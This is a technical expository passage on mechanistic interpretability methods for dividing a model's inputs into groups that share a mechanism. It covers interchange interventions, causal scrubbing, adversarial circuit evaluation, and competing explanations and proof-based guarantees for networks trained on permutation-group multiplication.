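Even with the same parts and the same prompts, the trace depends on the criterion it has to meet. Bushnaq and colleagues traced "The princess lost" and "The prince lost", which their model continues with "her" and "his". They first looked for the few pieces that are enough to give the right pronoun, and found six for each prompt, with none in common. Then they required the answer to survive harmful ablations of everything else as far as possible. This took 150 pieces for the princess and 160 for the prince, with 95 in common (a Jaccard index of 0.44). A researcher who grouped prompts by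 the small sets would see two unrelated mechanisms, but the larger sets suggest one shared mechanism with some gender-specific parts. The larger sets are better evidence, because the six pieces for the princess failed almost completely under harmful ablations.

Which prompts count as similar depends on the distance measure. Suppose one pair of prompts uses 10 edges each and shares none, while another pair uses 100 edges each and shares 85. The first pair differs in 20 edges and the second in 30, so the first pair is closer by a simple count. By the Jaccard index, the second pair is closer, with a score of 0.74 against 0 for the first. Rai and colleagues preferred the Jaccard measure because it gave better silhouette scores, which measure how compact and well separated the groups are. But compact, well-separated groups needn't correspond to different computations, as the sums of two and three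 numbers show.

There is no agreed way to set the number of groups. Marks and colleagues chose the number that gave the most groups containing more than one context, and Michaud and colleagues tried many numbers because they saw no way to know the right one in advance. The gap statistic's result depends on the steps before it, even though the method looks more objective. Rai and colleagues tried four combinations of clustering algorithm and compression method on one pool of IOI prompts in Qwen, and the gap statistic gave 3, 5, 6 and 7 groups.

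Finally, a person or a language model has to describe what the members of a group have in common, and both tend to notice subject matter before grammar. The people whom Marks and colleagues asked to describe features often named a topic, such as politics, and missed a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) builds this preference into its instructions, which direct the language model to sort the 50 most influential features on a prompt by meaning and never to create a group for a grammatical or structural pattern. Such features go into a category called "Ungrouped". The signal that marks the second of two names in an IOI sentence, which helps GPT-2 small with one of the two name orders, would probably end up there.

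## Can inputs be grouped by which explanation fits them?

Clustering methods such as DCD-Cluster group the inputs first, and researchers then work out what the model does in each group. Researchers can also start from the explanations. They write down several algorithms the model might use, test each one on the model, and assign each input to an algorithm that passes, so every group has a proposed explanation from the start.

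### Swapping one intermediate value

The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the model on a base input, but patch in one intermediate value from its run on a source input. They make the same replacement in the candidate algorithm and check whether the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

Suppose a model adds three numbers, with 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 as the base input and 3 + 9 + 5 = 17 as the source input. If the model adds the first two numbers before the third, some part of it should hold 6 in the base run and 12 in the source run. Replacing the 6 with the 12 should make the model answer 12 + 8 = 20. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model's answer matches the prediction.

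Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this measure compares only outputs, so the model's internal steps could still differ from the algorithm's. They would also compare the intermediate values directly and test several steps in a row, because small errors add up. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 10% of inputs.

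### Which inputs are interchangeable?

Causal scrubbing makes the link between explanations and categories exact. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. As Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains, the method starts from the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies which activations researchers can replace without changing the network's behaviour.

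Suppose we hypothesize that one attention head conveys only whether the units column has a carry. This divides all two-digit sums into two groups, and any two sums in the same group should be interchangeable for this head. Both 27 + 45 and 38 + 26 have a carry, so patching the head's activation from the second sum into the first should leave the answer at 72. If the model answers 74 instead, the head also conveys the units digit, and the group is too broad.

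Each component can have its own partition of the inputs, so researchers don't have to choose a single one for the whole circuit. For example, one head might treat all sums with a carry alike, while another distinguishes them by their tens digits.

Swapping activations between inputs in the same group can show that the groups are too coarse, but not that they are too fine. If every input has its own group, each activation can only be replaced with itself, so the hypothesis always passes. To justify a boundary between groups, researchers also need to swap activations across it and check that the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. Quirke and colleagues made both kinds of swap to study the carry in their small addition models. Both kinds fall under causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger (2025) extends to cover patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis.

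### Adding three numbers

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used interchange interventions to divide up the inputs. They trained GPT-2 small further until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They then considered seven values that the model might hold at a given layer. For the base and source above, each predicts a different answer after the swap:

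| Value that the patch replaces | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| First number | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Second number | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Third number | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| Sum of the first and second | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Sum of the first and third | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Sum of the second and third | 14 + 4 = 18 |
| Sum of all three | 17 |

For each candidate, distributed alignment search looked for a set of up to 256 directions in the residual stream that holds its value. The model held the three numbers separately through layer 4 and held only the full sum by layer 11. In between, the change was gradual, and no candidate except the full sum was accurate on all inputs. The sum of the first two numbers did better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 can't use the third number when it processes the second.

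The full sum passes at every layer, but this doesn't show how the model computes it. Replacing everything that affects the answer with its value from the source run gives the source's answer, whatever method the model uses. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call the full sum the trivial model and assign inputs to it only when no other candidate fits.

A candidate with 70% accuracy might describe the model fairly well on every input, or perfectly on some inputs and badly on others. To find out which inputs each candidate fits, Pîslar and colleagues built a graph for each one, with the 1,000 inputs as nodes. They ran the swap twice on every pair of inputs, with each input once as the base and once as the source. The edge between the two inputs has a weight of 1 if both swaps give the predicted answer, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

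They then assigned the inputs step by step:

1. Choose a faithfulness threshold, such as 0.9.
2. For each candidate, rank the inputs by how well connected they are in its graph.
3. Add inputs from the top of the ranking until the next one would bring the average edge weight in the group below the threshold.
4. Keep the largest group that any candidate produces, remove its inputs, and repeat with the rest.
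5. Assign the inputs left at the end to the trivial model.

For example, suppose inputs p, q and r have edges of 1, 1 and 0.5 between them, an average of 0.83. A fourth input, s, has an edge of 0.5 to r and 0 to the others. Adding s would lower the average to 3 / 6 = 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.8 the group stops at three inputs.

Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of the result as the share of inputs outside the trivial model. A lower threshold makes the explanation stronger but less faithful. In layer 7, combinations of candidates covered more inputs than any single candidate at thresholds of 0.9 and above, but the difference disappeared at 0.8.

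The groups don't necessarily correspond to different algorithms. The candidates describe how far the addition has got by layer 7, so the model could follow the same steps at different speeds on two inputs, which would put them in different groups. More than one candidate can also be true of the same input. If the model has added the first two numbers and still holds the third separately, both "sum of the first and second" and "third number" should pass. The input's group then depends on which candidate has the larger group, not on a difference in what the model does.

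### Boolean logic and the problem of easy tests

In a second experiment, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate expressions such as "not (not True and False)". Each expression has two truth values, an "and" or "or" between them, and three places where a "not" can appear, which gives 64 inputs. The model could evaluate the brackets first and then apply the outer "not", or it could use De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "(not A) or (not B)".

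In layer 10, no single candidate fitted more than about half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. Two pairs of candidates each fitted 75%. Both pairs combined the first truth value after its own "not", which is part of the first algorithm, with something used to compute that value. Another pair, which included a value from the De Morgan method, fitted 88%.

These figures need a baseline, because most of the swaps shouldn't change the answer. For example, one candidate holds the first truth value after its own "not" is applied. This value differs in half of random input pairs, and in half of those, the other side of the expression already determines the answer. Swapping the value should therefore leave the answer unchanged about 75% of the time, so a patch that had no effect on the model would score about 75%. That is close to the threshold of 0.8, at which every candidate covered all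 the inputs.

A patch with no effect could even reach perfect faithfulness on some groups. If the first value is true for every input in a group, swapping that value between those inputs should never change the answer. Such a group has 32 inputs, half of the total. A second candidate, the same value before its "not", could cover 16 of the other 32 in the same way. Together they would cover 48 inputs, or 75%.

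Pîslar and colleagues trained the patches to have the predicted effects, so the patches probably had some effect. But 75% coverage isn't good evidence for those candidates, because a patch with no effect could match it. The 88% coverage is better evidence, because such a patch couldn't cover more than 75% with one group per candidate. This objection applies less to the addition results, where a patch with no effect could cover at most 10% of the inputs per candidate, for example the 100 inputs whose first number is 7.

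A simple fix is to count only the swaps that should change the answer, or to report them separately. Researchers who use yes-or-no categories such as carries have the same problem, since about half of all random swaps don't change the carry.

### Do the groups hold up on new inputs?

The greedy procedure puts an input in a group because its swaps succeed, then uses the same swaps to score the group. A large group is unlikely to reach perfect faithfulness by chance, because in a group of 32 inputs all 992 swaps have to succeed. But at lower thresholds, inputs whose swaps succeeded by chance can get in, and the score will be somewhat too high.

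The search for directions adds to the problem. For the Boolean task, Pîslar and colleagues trained the search on 4,096 swaps, as many as there are possible combinations of base and source, so many of the swaps that decided the groups had probably already appeared in training.

Researchers could instead set some inputs aside before training and test the explanation on them at the end. Palumbo and colleagues recommend this kind of check, with a confidence interval for the failure rate. For example, if an explanation passes all 100 independent new tests, the 95% interval for its failure rate is 0 to 3.6%.

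To run such a test on groups, however, researchers need a rule that predicts which group a new input belongs to. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate their method with an imagined rule in which the model's procedure depends on whether the first number is at most 3, from 4 to 6, or larger. They don't describe what the inputs in their actual groups have in common. If no short rule exists, the result is a list of 1,000 labeled inputs, which would be of little use for numbers above 10. Fitting a decision tree to 700 of the labels and testing it on the other 300 would show whether the groups follow a simple rule.

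The choice of candidate explanations also limits which groups researchers can find. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the real structure. For example, none of the seven candidates for addition contains a carry or a units digit. If the model used these to handle sums above 20, those inputs would probably be assigned to the trivial model, or to a group that fitted them by accident.

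### Looking for inputs on which a circuit fails

To find categories nobody has thought of, researchers can look for inputs on which an existing explanation does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests three published circuits this way: the IOI circuit, a circuit for completing "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, and a circuit in a small four-layer model that predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation should describe next.

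They compared each circuit's output with the full model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when both give every possible next token the same probability and grows as the two differ. In one IOI test, where the corrupted prompt had the same place and object as the clean one, the divergence averaged 0.59 over a million pairs of prompts but reached 8.83 in the worst case. In such failures, the circuit usually repeats the giver's name. For a prompt in which Jacob has fun with Stephen and then gives someone a necklace, the full model's first choice was Stephen and the circuit's was Jacob.

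Eight of the ten worst prompts in this test involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the dataset's eight objects. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive on most sentences but become active when the object is romantic. Few researchers would have thought to divide IOI prompts by whether the object is romantic, since the task can be solved without looking at the object.

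A second test allowed any corrupted prompt, even one with a different place and object. "Kiss" and "necklace" again gave especially poor results. But in each of the ten worst cases, the right answer is a woman's name, the giver is a man, and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names. Four of the ten are about a basketball. Gender may therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of romance. Researchers could separate the two by testing romantic and ordinary objects with every pairing of men's and women's names.

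They would then have to find out what the circuit lacks. One way is to search for a circuit using only the kiss and necklace prompts, add its extra edges to the published circuit, and test the combined circuit on new romantic objects, such as a love letter. If the extra edges help with these objects but make no difference when the gift is a hammer, romantic objects are a real category for the model.

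The inputs a circuit handles badly can also have a simpler explanation in common. The year circuit does worst when the starting year is late in the century. After 1694, only the endings 95 to 99 are correct, but the corrupted prompt always uses a year ending in 01, after which nearly any ending is correct. The outputs for the two prompts are then as different as they can be, so whatever the circuit takes from the corrupted prompt distorts its output the most. Even so, the circuit's first choice matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases. The researchers couldn't confirm any pattern for the Python circuit.

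The search can only find failures among the prompts it tries. In the second test, the million pairs came from just 1,000 clean prompts. If a kind of prompt makes up one in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends also dividing inputs by whether the full model answers them correctly, which existing explanations rarely consider. On a prompt that the model gets wrong, a good circuit should give the same wrong answer. Suppose the model makes 100 mistakes, and the circuit repeats 50 of them, makes a different mistake on 30 prompts and answers 20 correctly. Those 20 correct answers show that the circuit leaves out something that helps cause the model's mistakes, even though a measure of task accuracy would count them as successes.

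### Two accounts of the same small network

Researchers have disagreed about how to divide the inputs even on a task small enough to test completely. The task is multiplication in the group S₅, which consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the result is always one of the same 120. Each input is a pair of rearrangements, so there are 14,400 inputs.

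Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on this kind of task and proposed that they use representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for the inputs a and b and compares the product with every possible answer c, using the score

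score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. In the simplest representation, the trace is the number of objects that c puts in the same place as a and b combined. It is highest, at 5, when c is the right answer. This account has no input categories, because the network does the same thing for every input.

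In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and described it using categories called cosets. A coset is one of the equal-sized sets into which a smaller collection of rearrangements divides the full collection. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements by where they put the first object gives five cosets of 24.

A neuron in their account might check whether the first object ends up in fifth place. It receives one number from each rearrangement. The first number depends only on where the first rearrangement puts the object, and the second only on which place the second rearrangement moves to fifth:

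| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rearrangement moves the object here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Second rearrangement moves this place to fifth | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the two places match, the numbers add up to zero and the object ends up in fifth place. The neuron is active only when the total is positive, which happens in 10 of the 25 combinations, and the object never ends up fifth in those. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active in the 10 combinations where the first neuron's total is negative. With enough such neurons, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

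To find the cosets, Stander and colleagues tried all 156 subgroups of S₅ and compared how much each neuron's input varied within each coset with how much it varied over all inputs. For over 99% of neurons, some division into cosets reduced the variation, usually to almost nothing. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.

They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. They also argued that most of the evidence for the representation account fits their own account too. For example, the network's score for c follows the trace, but it would also do so if the network counted the cosets that c shares with the right answer.

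They tested their account with several interventions. Reversing the sign of one input to the neurons brought accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the neurons' activation function with the absolute value made the network more confident in the right answer, as their account predicts.

But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in networks that can't be using cosets. They repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the answer starts again from 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, there are no smaller collections to form useful cosets. Reversing one sign again gave 0% accuracy, reversing both preserved accuracy, and taking the absolute value helped. The pattern therefore doesn't support the coset account, because an intervention supports an account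 only if other plausible accounts predict a different result.

### How both accounts can be partly right

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the two accounts describe different aspects of the same neurons. The matrices of a representation can rearrange a fixed set of vectors among themselves. For S₅, the main example is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The network has neurons for each pair of these vectors, 25 pairs in all, and together they compute

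f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹ z y⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

where x and y are the inputs, z is a possible answer, b and b′ run over the five vectors, a is a fixed vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

If z is right, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place. Pairs with b = b′ then contribute nothing, because their last factor is zero. Any two different unit vectors in this set have a product of −1/4, so every other pair adds a quarter of its last factor to the score. If z is wrong, the matrix moves some b′ onto a different b. Their product becomes 1, and the pair subtracts its whole last factor instead. The right answer therefore gets the highest score.

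The neurons' inputs are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, and come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Each neuron therefore sorts the inputs into categories. But in the formula, the score depends only on how z differs from the right answer, so all the neurons together handle every input the same way. A researcher who looked at which neurons are active on each input would find many different sets and might infer many mechanisms, although one formula covers all 14,400 inputs.

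### Judging a division by the length of a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned each into a proof that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the network, and the proof is as long as the list of inputs. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof.

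Their proof first builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this ideal network treats all inputs alike, a single run shows by how much its right answer beats the others. The proof then calculates the furthest the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. If the right answer wins by 10 and the error can change the difference by at most 7, the real network must also be right. They tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅:

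| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Every input checked | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and close to zero for the rest. Many of the networks near zero didn't follow the formula, for example because they lacked neurons for some of the pairs. In the 55 networks without these known exceptions, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs showed that the explanation covers only some networks, even though the neurons in all of them looked as both earlier accounts had described.

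The same standard could apply to a division of inputs into cases. A proof with more cases takes longer, so a new case is worth adding only if it tightens the guarantee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof for an addition model treats all sums alike, takes one second and guarantees 60% accuracy. Splitting the sums by whether they have a carry takes 1.5 seconds and guarantees 95%. Splitting them by coin toss takes just as long but still guarantees only 60%. By this standard only the carry split is useful, and nobody has to decide how much overlap between two circuits is enough. Giving every input its own case is the same as checking every input.

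Proofs also avoid the problem of choosing and testing a group on the same data. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran their automatic search for the vectors several times on each network and kept the version with the best guarantee. This would inflate the result of an ordinary experiment, but it doesn't inflate the guarantee, because a valid proof holds for all the inputs no matter how its author found it.

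A researcher still has to decide how much extra proof length a tighter guarantee is worth, and what to prove. The same approach gave no meaningful guarantee for the network's loss, which also depends on how confident the network is. A poor guarantee is also weak evidence against an explanation, because the person translating the explanation into a proof may do it badly. The coset account got a guarantee of 0% in every network although its main observation was correct, partly because it doesn't specify exactly which values the neurons take, so the proof has to cover the worst case.

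The method also quickly becomes harder to apply as the task or the network grows. For the group A₅, which contains only the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, 78% of the networks violated the formula. These networks all have a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, the proof would have to allow for the largest possible error at each layer and its effects on all later layers, so the guarantee could easily fall to zero. Language models have far too many inputs to check one by one, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Most language tasks also have no formula for the right answer.
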